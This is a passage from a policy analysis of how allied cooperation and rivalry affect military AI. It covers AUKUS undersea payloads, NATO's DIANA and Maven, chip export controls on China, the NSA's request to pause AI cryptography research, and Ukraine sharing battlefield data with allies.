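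Ministers have since sided with those who think AUKUS is too slow. When they announced the undersea "signature project" on 30 May 2026, the British defence secretary, John Healey, admitted that AUKUS had "talked too much and delivered too little", according to Baird Maritime's *AUKUS pillar two lunges for an operational capability*. The article calls the 2027 delivery date "a big if". The date is ambitious, since it gives the partners between seven and 19 months from the announcement.

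The partners have made the date more plausible by starting with payloads that each country develops separately. Britain leads on three, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*. They are a synthetic aperture sonar, which combines echoes as the vehicle moves to build a detailed picture; a submarine-detecting sensor that the vehicle drops off; and a device that affects a target without explosives.

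When one country is responsible for a whole payload, such as a sonar, the work doesn't have to be split between countries the way the Eurofighter's left and right wings were. The governments still have to agree on how payloads connect to vehicles, but work on the sonar can continue while they argue about that. The later phase of joint development will be more like the Eurofighter, and delays seem more likely then.

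The partners have held several demonstrations in the meantime. Early in 2026 they tested around 30 technologies in Australia during the Maritime Big Play exercise series, according to Shephard Media's *What capabilities are being tested under AUKUS Pillar II?*. In September a 12-metre British undersea drone, Excalibur, fired a heavyweight torpedo that the United States and Australia had developed together. Neither Britain nor the United States had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed submarine before.

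The largest demonstration ran from 5 to 25 October off southern California and involved more than 40 technologies. It included live firing, attacks on targets, undersea warfare and resupply under threat. Its stated purpose was to get crewed and uncrewed systems from three countries to work as one force. The Vanguard USA's *AUKUS partners test 40-plus autonomous, crewed systems* notes that the US Navy did not identify the technologies or say which of them, if any, might enter the fleet.

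In his December 2026 brief for ASPI, Bryce Barros described this gap between demonstrations and fielding only as a risk, but the dates support his concern. The signature project came three years after the Upavon trial, and in October Shephard Media's *Five years on* reported that the governments had not yet said what would follow it. Edel (2026), in *AUKUS Turns Five*, makes a similar judgement of the whole partnership, saying it has built "scaffolding" and must now prove that it can bear weight.

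### NATO's accelerator and its shopping

NATO has tried two different ways of getting AI to its members. Its Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) helps small companies adapt civilian technology for military use. DIANA sets a problem, such as sensing underwater, and gives the companies it chooses a grant, advice and access to test centres across the alliance. The first grants were €100,000 each, with up to €300,000 more for companies that reached a second stage.

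NATO's leaders agreed to create the DIANA accelerator in June 2021, and its first 44 companies started at the beginning of 2024. Their initial grants totalled €4.4 million, too little to develop a weapon. AUKUS runs a similar but smaller contest, whose four latest winners share £3 million. Since companies develop their own products, the allies do not have to negotiate a common design. But an accelerator does not buy in quantity, so a company that finishes the programme still has to find a defence ministry with a budget, and then perhaps sell to NATO's other 31 members one by one. In 2025 NATO's members agreed a plan to adopt new technology within two years at most, which suggests they knew that adoption was harder than finding companies.

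NATO's purchase of the Maven Smart System was much faster. Its military command said the purchase took six months from setting out the requirement to signing the contract in March 2025, making it one of the quickest in the alliance's history. The command expected to start using the system within another 30 days.

Britain and the United States are trying something between a joint programme and separate national ones. On 22 September 2026 the British government announced the start of work on an AI and autonomy partnership. According to *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the Pentagon's AI office will work with the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce on "trusted, interoperable capabilities". The aims include detecting threats to sea lanes and airspace.

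The choice of offices is promising because the Pentagon's AI office already runs software that soldiers use, and the British taskforce, set up in June 2026, is exempt from the ministry's standard financial and procedural controls. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* describes the taskforce's job as getting AI tools to the armed forces. With only two partners, there are also fewer approvals to wait for. But the announcement named no first system or delivery date, so for now it is evidence only of intent. It is also unclear whether the partnership would protect British forces from another order like June's on Anthropic's models.

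### Buying a finished system or developing one together

The table compares these routes with an American programme that involved no allies.

| Programme | Approach | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter | Four countries develop one aircraft | Agreement in 1985 | In service in 2003 |
| AUKUS undersea payloads | Each country first builds payloads that fit all three fleets | May 2026 | First due in 2027 |
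| NATO's Maven | The alliance buys an American system | About September 2024 | Contract in March 2025 |
| Replicator | The United States buys drones for its own forces | August 2023 | Hundreds of drones by August 2025, against a promise of thousands |

NATO bought Maven in six months, but the Pentagon had already spent more than seven years on it, so buying is not as quick as it looks. An alliance can buy only what a member or a company has already built, and in wartime the most urgent needs are often new.

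The contract date is also a poor guide to when forces will field the system. It went to NATO's own command, but each member's army, navy and air force still has to decide whether to buy the system and connect it to national data. Even the US Marine Corps did not get service-wide access until October 2026.

Developing a system together makes more sense when a buyer wants to change the product often. A country that buys a closed targeting system has to ask the supplier to add a new type of enemy vehicle, and may wait behind the supplier's other customers. If its engineers helped build the model, they can retrain it themselves, as the teams did at Upavon, and they learn skills that help with the next system. But a small military that needs a system this year can't wait for its engineers to learn.

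Replicator is the fairest comparison for AUKUS Pillar 2, because both aimed to field autonomous systems quickly. Replicator had a single government, a single set of export rules and strong political support, yet it delivered only a fraction of what officials had promised. Having several partners therefore cannot fully explain Pillar 2's slow start. But Replicator gave soldiers equipment within two years, while Pillar 2 was still running trials two years after its first one. The gap will look much smaller if the undersea payloads arrive in 2027.

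### What slows allies down

The problems AUKUS officials are working on are old, though AI makes some of them worse. Six European countries drew up a list of obstacles to joint weapons work in 1998, and Britain and the United States did the same in 2000. According to the National Audit Office, both lists included export procedures, classified information, intellectual property and differing military requirements.

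**Requirements.** NATO and its European members have long kept databases of each country's planned purchases to find common needs, but few joint programmes have resulted. One group of nine countries took six years to draft an outline requirement for a short-range anti-tank weapon, and its members thought the result met none of their countries' needs. In the British survey, 83% of joint programmes began with working-level contacts between officials.

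A common requirement for AI has to cover mistakes as well as performance. Australia wants to monitor the 15 undersea cables that carry almost all its internet traffic. If the monitoring software mistakes a whale for a submarine, the navy can send a drone to check. A crew about to fire a torpedo needs much stronger evidence. Two navies could therefore share a sonar model and still disagree about how strong the evidence must be before it raises an alarm.

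Classification can make models hard to share within a joint programme. People can sometimes work out from a model what it was trained on, so a model trained on secret footage may have to be secret too. Australia, Britain and the United States have shared intelligence for decades, which makes sharing such models easier. NATO's 32 members do not all see one another's secrets, and a model trained on everyone's data might be available only to those cleared for the most sensitive part of it.

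Export licences work reasonably well for a radar that stays the same for ten years, but software that engineers retrain every week would have 52 versions a year. A licence can cover a series of versions, but officials then have to approve changes before they know what the changes will be. The 2024 exemption removes this problem for most AUKUS work, but not for excluded technologies or for partners outside the three countries.

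**Data rights.** If a British company trains a model on Australian and American footage and a fourth country wants to buy it, Australia might object because its footage shows what its sensors can see, and the United States might want a share of the price. The company also needs to know whether it can use the improved model in its next product. Partners can settle these questions in a contract before work starts, but that is when they know least about what the model will be worth.

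If each ally insists on its own security approval, and each approval takes the 18 months that American software sometimes needs, three approvals in a row would take four and a half years. Doing them at the same time, or accepting one partner's result, would take 18 months. The Pentagon is trying to get its own offices to accept one another's approvals, and persuading it to accept a foreign one may be harder.

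Retraining a model during a flight makes testing harder still, because nobody has tested the new version. At Upavon the worst likely outcome was a wrong label on a screen. Before such a model guides a weapon, the allies would have to decide which tests to repeat after every change. They could agree in advance on an image test that each new version must pass, and a computer could run it in minutes. But the test would have to include pictures of some of the newest enemy equipment, which are the ones each ally is least willing to share.

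## Does shutting a rival out slow it down?

Allies that struggle to share technology with one another must also agree on what to withhold from their rivals. No country makes every part of an advanced AI chip, so the United States cannot cut off China's supply on its own. Its export controls on chips work only if the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea cooperate.

### Three ways to get computing power

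In October 2022, the American government began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, citing partly military reasons. When the Commerce Department tightened the rules in December 2024, it said it wanted to impair China's ability to make chips for "the next generation of advanced weapon systems" and for AI (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024).

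A Chinese company that wants computing power can buy foreign chips, rent them or have chips made in China. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The US government bars China from buying Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Since January 2026, the government has considered, case by case, applications to sell China the older H200. Nvidia may send China no more than half as many as it ships to American customers, and a third party in the United States must test the chips first, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

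The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so Washington can control what a Taiwanese factory sells. In December 2024, Washington added new versions of this rule and controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make for AI chips (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). It exempted chipmaking machines from Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls, but not those from South Korea or Taiwan.

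Chinese companies found it easier to rent computing power abroad than to get the chips themselves. As American export rules tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring exporters to get a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 H200 chips provide. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to those four countries or Brazil, unless the recipient is American. One legal analysis, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), questions whether the department has the authority for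 all of this, since it had earlier backed a bill to give it power over remote access and Congress never passed it.

Chinese factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, to make advanced chips. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has not let the company sell them to China since 2019. In 2023 the government extended the ban to the best of the older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026).

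Chinese factories can still buy other DUV machines. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can also maintain advanced machines in Chinese factories, while American law forbids American toolmakers from doing so (ChinaTalk, *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*). Some chips may also reach China illegally. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, is accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

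### Getting allies to stop selling

Allies can free ride on export controls much as they do on defence. If ASML stopped selling DUV machines but Nikon in Japan kept selling them, the Netherlands would lose the sales and China would still get machines. Each ally would therefore like the others to stop first.

The delay gave Chinese companies time to stock up. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate in the Hindustan Times article, China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since late 2023, to 340 or more.

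The Match Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would bar China from buying most of the DUV machines still available to it. American officials would have 150 days to get allies to adopt similar controls, and if the allies did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to their equipment, according to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The original bill also named five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, so that no administration could quietly ease the restrictions on them, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports.

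By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that they also attached two others. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips sent abroad. None of the three was law yet.

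The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told his parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026) quotes the prime minister, Rob Jetten, as calling the bill "extremely unwise", though the article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, which has an interest in playing up the quarrel. The Dutch have a lot to lose, since China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Congress has made one concession to the toolmakers. The earlier text would have forbidden ASML to service restricted machines in China, but the new one lets it apply for American permission to do so.

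Washington also has to consider what China can withhold. Washington has suspended a rule that would extend its export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, and in return Beijing has suspended limits on exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and many weapons. The American suspension runs until 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

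### Costlier computing or home-made substitutes

Supporters of controls expect them to slow China by making computing more expensive. SMIC uses DUV machines to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. Industry insiders estimate that about 40% of the chips on each wafer are usable, compared with the usual 80%, according to the Hindustan Times article. At that rate, SMIC would need two wafers to get as many working chips as another factory gets from one, and each wafer also takes longer to process.

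How much delay this causes depends on how quickly methods improve. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that is right, a laboratory with half as much computing as its rival would reach the same level about eight months later, and one with an eighth as much would reach it about two years later. The lag would stay the same as long as the ratio did and both sides learned of new methods at the same time.

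Critics think export controls will mainly push China to build substitutes. A Chinese factory that cannot count on ASML has a reason to buy a worse machine from a Chinese company, which can use the money to improve its machines. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers accounted for more than a quarter of the chipmaking tools sold in China in 2026, up from less than a tenth in 2021. The controls probably explain only some of this growth, since Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022.

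Export controls could slow the allies as well as China, because toolmakers that lose Chinese customers will have less money for the research that keeps them ahead.

### When a supplier becomes risky

*Foreign Political Risk and Technological Change* (Flynn, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tested the substitution argument across the whole economy. The study used patents filed in the United States and an index that has scored political risk in 147 countries since 1984. The index combines 12 factors, such as corruption, conflict and the military's role in politics. For each industry, the researchers calculated how much it relied on imports from risky countries.

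Their measure multiplies each country's risk by the square of its share of the industry's imports, so dependence on a single supplier counts for more. If an industry buys everything from one country, that country's risk has a weight of 1. If it buys equally from four countries with the same risk, each has a weight of 0.0625, for a total of 0.25. For most of the analysis, the economists fixed the shares at their pre-2000 average because companies may change suppliers in response to risk.

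In the United States, an industry whose exposure to the risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, later filed about 22% more patents. The effect was larger over decades than from year to year. Patents did not rise before the risk did, which suggests the risk caused the increase. As a further check, the economists looked at risk in the countries that bought an industry's exports and found no effect.

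They explain the result as a kind of insurance. Companies of middling productivity can invent a substitute in case the foreign supplier fails them, while the least productive import regardless and the most productive never needed the foreign input. The American data fit this fairly well. Companies between the 75th and 90th percentiles for earlier patenting responded most, those in the top tenth about half as strongly, and those in the bottom quarter hardly at all. Companies filed nearly all of the extra patents, and government-owned patents did not rise.

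Across many countries, political risk in non-allied suppliers led to more patents, while risk in allied ones had no detectable effect. This difference came mainly from changes in how the supplier country was governed. Wars had a similar effect whether or not the supplier was an ally, presumably because a war can stop deliveries to allies too. The economists also found that when political risk rises, governments are more likely to restrict trade with non-allies than with allies.

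These effects were much smaller than the American figure. In the main estimate, doubling the risk from non-allied suppliers would raise an industry's patents by about 2% the next year. The overall response was concentrated in industries and countries that already had many patents, and the others showed almost none. China already does a great deal of research, so substitution should work best in countries like it. Denial might hold back a poorer rival for longer.

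The study supports critics of export controls only indirectly, because it concerns political risk in general, most of the risky suppliers keep selling, and patent counts do not measure speed. A ban on lithography machines is probably harder to invent around than most bans, because it removes equipment that engineers need to make and test better chips. Flynn and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a study that found Chinese companies increased their research after the United States restricted some exports in 2007.

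### When a leader should share

*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) examines when it makes sense for the leading country to cut off an importer's access to its technology.

In one model, a leader and a laggard each divide their resources between weapons and consumer goods, and better dual-use technology makes a country more productive at both. Each country keeps its own goods in peace, but in a conflict all the goods are pooled and each country gets a share equal to its share of the weapons. Sharing technology therefore makes the pool bigger, which is good for the leader, but it also leads both countries to arm more.

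Suppose the leader can produce 100 units of weapons and goods combined, and sharing would raise the laggard to 100 as well. The table, calculated from the model's equations, shows how many goods the leader can expect to consume.

| Laggard's output before sharing | Chance of conflict | Leader blocks | Leader shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 64 | 50 |
| 20 | 100% | 42 | 50 |
| 5 | 10% | 93 | 95 |
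| 20 | 10% | 93 | 95 |

In the first row, the laggard spends all 5 of its units on weapons. The leader needs only 18 units of weapons to keep 64 of the remaining 82 units of goods (78%). If it shared its technology, both countries would spend 50 units on weapons and each would get 50 of the 100 units of goods. In the second row, the laggard is already strong enough to take a large share of the goods, so the leader does better if there are more goods to divide.

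Camacho and colleagues conclude that a leader is more likely to block a transfer when the technological gap is wide, when conflict is likely and when the laggard can absorb little of the technology. In the second row, if the laggard could reach only 30 units, it would spend them all on weapons and the leader would end up with 35, so the leader would do better to block the transfer. This could keep a poor country with a hostile rich neighbour poor, in what they call a "low-technology trap".

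A test of these predictions used patents that inventors filed across borders between 1995 and 2018, with sanctions as a sign of conflict. Fewer patents flowed from leaders to laggards under the conditions the model describes. The support is modest because sanctions also reduce trade, and companies have less reason to patent in a country where they cannot sell.

The model fits American policy reasonably well. Washington is strictest about lithography, where China is far behind, and has been willing to sell an older AI chip. But conflict in the model destroys nothing, so it makes sharing with an enemy look safer than it is. The model also leaves out the two main ways around American controls, because the laggard cannot turn to another supplier or invent the technology itself.

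### Chinese models and chips in 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one scale, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese AI models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to 14 months. This estimate is probably a better guide than the narrow American lead on Arena, because the users who vote there may not notice differences that matter on hard tasks.

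It is hard to say how much of that gap the controls caused, since Epoch AI's figures begin after the controls did. If Chinese laboratories had a fifth of the computing, in line with the fivefold gap in cloud companies' spending, the estimate by Ho and colleagues would put them roughly a year and a half behind. The actual lag is less than half that, probably because methods spread quickly between countries and offset much of the shortage of chips.

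Chinese developers have said the chip shortage matters. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In a December 2025 technical report, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that their model knew less about the world than the best closed models because they had used less computing power to train it. These statements are fairly credible because a Chinese company gains little by telling Washington that its controls work, but they do not cover the newest Chinese models.

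There are few reliable figures on how many AI chips China makes. Its factories seem to be close to the limit of what deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines can do. David Dai of Bernstein says chipmakers there "are not able to shrink any more", meaning that they cannot fit smaller circuits onto a chip. If so, even a large stock of these machines would help them make more chips of the present kind but not better ones.

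The Chinese government has also kept out some foreign chips. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into mainland China, although Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Republic World, drawing on Reuters, reports that Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on American technology even as Chinese companies need more computing power. This looks like the insurance that Flynn and colleagues describe, but on a national scale. Beijing seems willing to slow its AI companies now to give its chipmakers customers, so American controls are no longer the only reason Chinese laboratories are short of chips.

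The evidence therefore fits both predictions, over different periods. Controls are probably delaying Chinese laboratories by some months at present, but they also strengthen the suppliers that could make later controls less effective.

The effect on Chinese military AI is probably smaller. A drone that recognises tanks uses a small model, which can probably run on chips China already makes in large numbers. The controls matter more for work that needs big data centres, such as running many copies of a large model to analyse intelligence or look for software flaws. If the Chinese army takes years to adopt new models, as Scharre thinks the American one does, a delay of some months in developing them may hardly affect the AI its units have.

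### Keeping mathematics secret

Governments can also withhold knowledge from a rival by keeping research secret. In late 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, tried to do this with AI research on cryptography.

Since the summer at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had been telling the government that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in HeadTopics' *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research*.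 Among other things, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement. The same day, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described an effort by the government and the companies to calm fears about encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

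In her essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research. She supports careful disclosure of weaknesses but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause would delay American researchers while others carried on.

Her argument is strong because a rival can find a mathematical result without stealing it. The American companies made their progress with general AI models, and Chinese laboratories may have equally good ones within a year. Secrecy would then delay them by months, which helps only if banks, governments and armies use that time to replace weak encryption. The NSA has published guidance on doing so, but replacing encryption across a whole country usually takes years. Chip controls could lengthen the delay,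 because they would make an attack that needs enormous computing power harder for a Chinese laboratory to find and use.

Secrecy also affects allies. When Congress cut Britain off from nuclear research in 1946, the British at least knew what they had lost access to. This time some of them seem to know the substance of the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid. Other allies may know less, and an ally that has not heard which codes are weak could go on using them to protect secrets the United States has shared with it.

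## How rivalry and alliance act on each other in practice

The United States has kept its new cryptography research within a small group, but in 2026 Ukraine began letting allied companies train AI on footage from the front, one of its most valuable secrets. It did so because it is fighting a larger enemy and wants its allies' help in return.

### Weapons that change every few weeks

According to CEPA, Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the American research organisation CNA, found that Russia and Ukraine develop new drones, and new defences against them, on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thinks a cycle usually takes a few months but occasionally a few weeks. C-UAS Hub, a website about defence against drones, gives a figure of six weeks for changes in drone design.

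Larger changes take longer. Russia imported Iranian Shahed attack drones in 2022 and then built its own version, the Geran-2, whose piston engine gives it a top speed of about 185 km/h. In April 2024 Brave1, Ukraine's state defence technology agency, opened a competition for cheap drones that could chase and destroy them, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026). These interceptors worked so well that Russia shifted production towards jet-powered drones, which reach 500 to 600 km/h. The table covers the contest through 2026. Most of its figures come from Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026).

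| 2026 | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| May | Launches nearly 7,500 attack drones, its monthly peak | Shoots down about 95% of piston-engined drones at best |
| June and July | Launches five times as many jet drones in July as in June | Shoots down only 50–60% of jet drones early in the summer |
| August | Makes about 3,000 jet drones a month | Puts its first jet-powered interceptor into service on 21 August |
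| Early December | Strikes Kyiv with drones that guide themselves | Shoots down 77.4% of jet drones |

The December interception rate comes from the Ukrainian General Staff, as reported in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). Of every 1,000 jet drones, 450 would get through at an interception rate of 55%, 226 at 77.4%, and 50 at the 95% Ukraine achieved against the older drones. So in a few months Ukraine had reversed a little over half of the drop in its interception rate that came with the jets.

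The August interceptor was a slower response than it appears in the table. A senior Ukrainian engineer told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had introduced its jets gradually, giving designers warning, and that his team already had prototypes fast enough to catch them.

Ukraine's interceptors also slowed Russia in one way. Jet drones cost more and are harder to build, and Russia's total drone launches fell below 6,000 in June and below 5,000 in July.

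The AI in these drones has changed more slowly than the aircraft. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia began developing autonomous guidance in 2023 and that some of its designs can now find, select and strike a target without an operator. Ukraine's faster interceptors use AI to steer just before impact, according to The Strategist. Engineers can change a drone's radio or engine without touching its software, but a drone that chooses its own targets needs training data, a small computer that can survive the flight, and a lot of testing.

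The war has therefore sped up development and fielding much more clearly than research. Soldiers tell manufacturers within days what failed, and few peacetime programmes learn so quickly whether a change worked. Failures are also cheap, since a typical Ukrainian interceptor costs around $2,300. Horowitz, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, credits Ukraine's longer-range drones and greater autonomy against jamming with reversing recent Russian gains.

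### What Ukraine's allies give and get

Foreign money affects how many drones Ukraine builds. By 2025 more than 500 Ukrainian companies were together making 4.5 million first-person-view drones a year. A pilot flies this type of drone using video from its camera. The Australian Army Research Centre estimated that the companies could double their output in 2026 if international funding continued.

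Allies also supply software. The American company Palantir built the Dataroom, a secure online workspace where Ukrainian companies train and check their algorithms on military data (Gosselin-Malo, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, 2026). More than 100 companies had access by June, but neither side has published the commercial terms or said who owns what (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*, 2026).

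In return, Ukraine offers data. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its defence minister, called the data one of the country's "cards" in negotiations, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. In March 2026 he opened a platform on which allies could train drone software, and in April he promised German partners data from DELTA, the system Ukrainian units use to track the battlefield. In August Britain became the first foreign country to get access to Avengers AI Labs, the defence ministry's own platform for training models.

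Avengers holds about five million labelled images and video frames. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on its data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70% of enemy targets, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, sets out the terms for Britain:

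- Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, so that it does not endanger troops who are still fighting.
- British companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the footage.
- The British defence ministry will choose up to a dozen companies. It particularly wants technology that works when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable.

These terms remove part of the reason allies are reluctant to share footage, since a company can train a model without ever holding the video. But if drone designs change every six weeks and the footage is three months old, the delay means British engineers are training their software on drones two generations out of date. The delay matters less for recognising tanks, which look much the same from one year to the next.

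Few allied systems have used the data so far. The first British system close to deployment turns buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that protects military bases from protesters and spies, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Britain and Ukraine are also exploring low-power AI chips for drones. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering using the data to identify targets and support commanders' decisions.

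The threat from Russia has lowered barriers between Britain and Ukraine that normally last for years. Britain has agreed that the arms company MBDA can release classified information about British parts of the SCALP long-range missile, so that Ukraine can assemble it locally. But the data have moved slowly by Ukrainian standards. Britain announced in June 2025 that front-line data sets would go to its drone manufacturers, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). Fifteen months later, it was still inviting companies to propose uses for Avengers. At a rate of one new drone design every six weeks, that is enough time for about ten designs.

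Britain's own budget caused some of the delay in using Ukrainian help. By May 2026, the company Applied Intuition had flown a British attack drone more than 200 times with advice from Ukraine, but it was waiting for the defence ministry to decide on more funding. The ministry and the Treasury had disagreed about an investment plan that was due the previous autumn, according to RBC-Ukraine.

### Do distant wars speed up the great powers?

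Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that wars between smaller states, or between a great power and a smaller one, can speed up arming among the great powers. Such a war shows which weapons work, and the knowledge spreads. Governments that are not fighting then worry that a rival has learned more than they have. Kempkey and colleagues think it "likely" that these wars accelerate competition in military AI, meaning a probability of roughly 55 to 75% on the British intelligence scale they use. There are many wars to learn from, since researchers counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946.

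Evidence from the United States offers some support for this. Pete Hegseth drew on Ukraine when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. The Kyiv Independent reports that during the war with Iran, Iranian drones got through American air defences in the Gulf and did billions of dollars in damage, and Ukrainian specialists and interceptors came to help defend American bases. In that case, a war in Europe changed within months what American forces were using in a different war.

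Kempkey and colleagues say they are judging the direction of an effect and not its size, and there is reason to think the size varies a great deal. Congress has not approved most of the money the Pentagon wants for drones, even after seeing how they are used in Ukraine. China was already planning for "intelligent warfare" in 2019. Ukraine's lessons may not transfer well either. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, much further than most small Ukrainian attack drones can fly, so American and Chinese planners who copied Ukraine's arsenal would have the wrong aircraft. They could still use Ukraine's methods for training software to cope with jamming.

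### What Russia gets from Iran, China and North Korea

Russia has allies and suppliers too. Iran sold it finished drones and then helped it make them at Yelabuga, in Tatarstan. Defence24 puts Russian production at about 2,800 drones in all of 2023 and 5,800 a month in 2026, roughly 25 times the 2023 monthly average. Buying an existing design let Russia skip most of the development, much as buying Maven did for NATO. Russia then changed the design on its own and depended less on Iran as its factory grew.

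China mainly contributes components, which it sells to both Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine's drones rely heavily on Chinese motors, sensors, battery cells and rare earths, according to the Hudson Institute, and both armies use Mavic drones from the Chinese company DJI for reconnaissance. This trade speeds up production in whichever country is buying.

Russia and China may also be developing some weapons together. European intelligence officials said in 2024 that a subsidiary of the Russian state arms company Almaz-Antey had developed and tested a long-range attack drone in China with help from Chinese specialists. The Chinese foreign ministry said it knew of no such project.

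North Korea has sent Russia shells, ballistic missiles and, from late 2024, more than 10,000 soldiers. Those soldiers have learned to fight under drones, which they could not have learned from exercises at home. Ukraine's military intelligence chief said in 2025 that Russia was also helping North Korea make Geran drones. If so, the design has passed from Iran to Russia to North Korea in about three years, with each country providing something the other lacked.

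Kempkey and colleagues describe a "knowledge exchange network" already operating among the four states. The description fits drones, but there is much less public evidence of joint AI research. Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, announced plans in 2025 for AI research with Chinese scientists, but the project appears to be civilian. No publicly known exchange among the four resembles the Ukrainian arrangement, in which one country's combat footage is used to train another country's models. Secret exchanges would leave little public evidence, though, and the four governments have more reason than Ukraine's to hide them.

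Russia seems to want independence from its partners. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that Russian policy documents at every level of government treat AI and unmanned systems as strategic priorities. But Russian engineers still need foreign parts. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence examined the V2U, a Russian drone that can search for and select its own targets, and found a small Chinese computer built around a chip from the American company Nvidia. Such boards are hard to keep out of any country. Russian developers can also download Chinese open-weight models without asking permission, so Russia can benefit from Chinese AI research without an alliance.

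These exchanges have therefore shortened Russian development and fielding, and probably North Korean fielding too. Their effect on AI research looks small.

### An alliance that alarms its rival

Allied progress can also make a rival work faster. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons, including Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres towards its target at many times the speed of sound. He presented them as an answer to American missile defences, including the sites in Romania and Poland that are part of NATO's shield. Russia put the first Avangard missiles on duty in December 2019.

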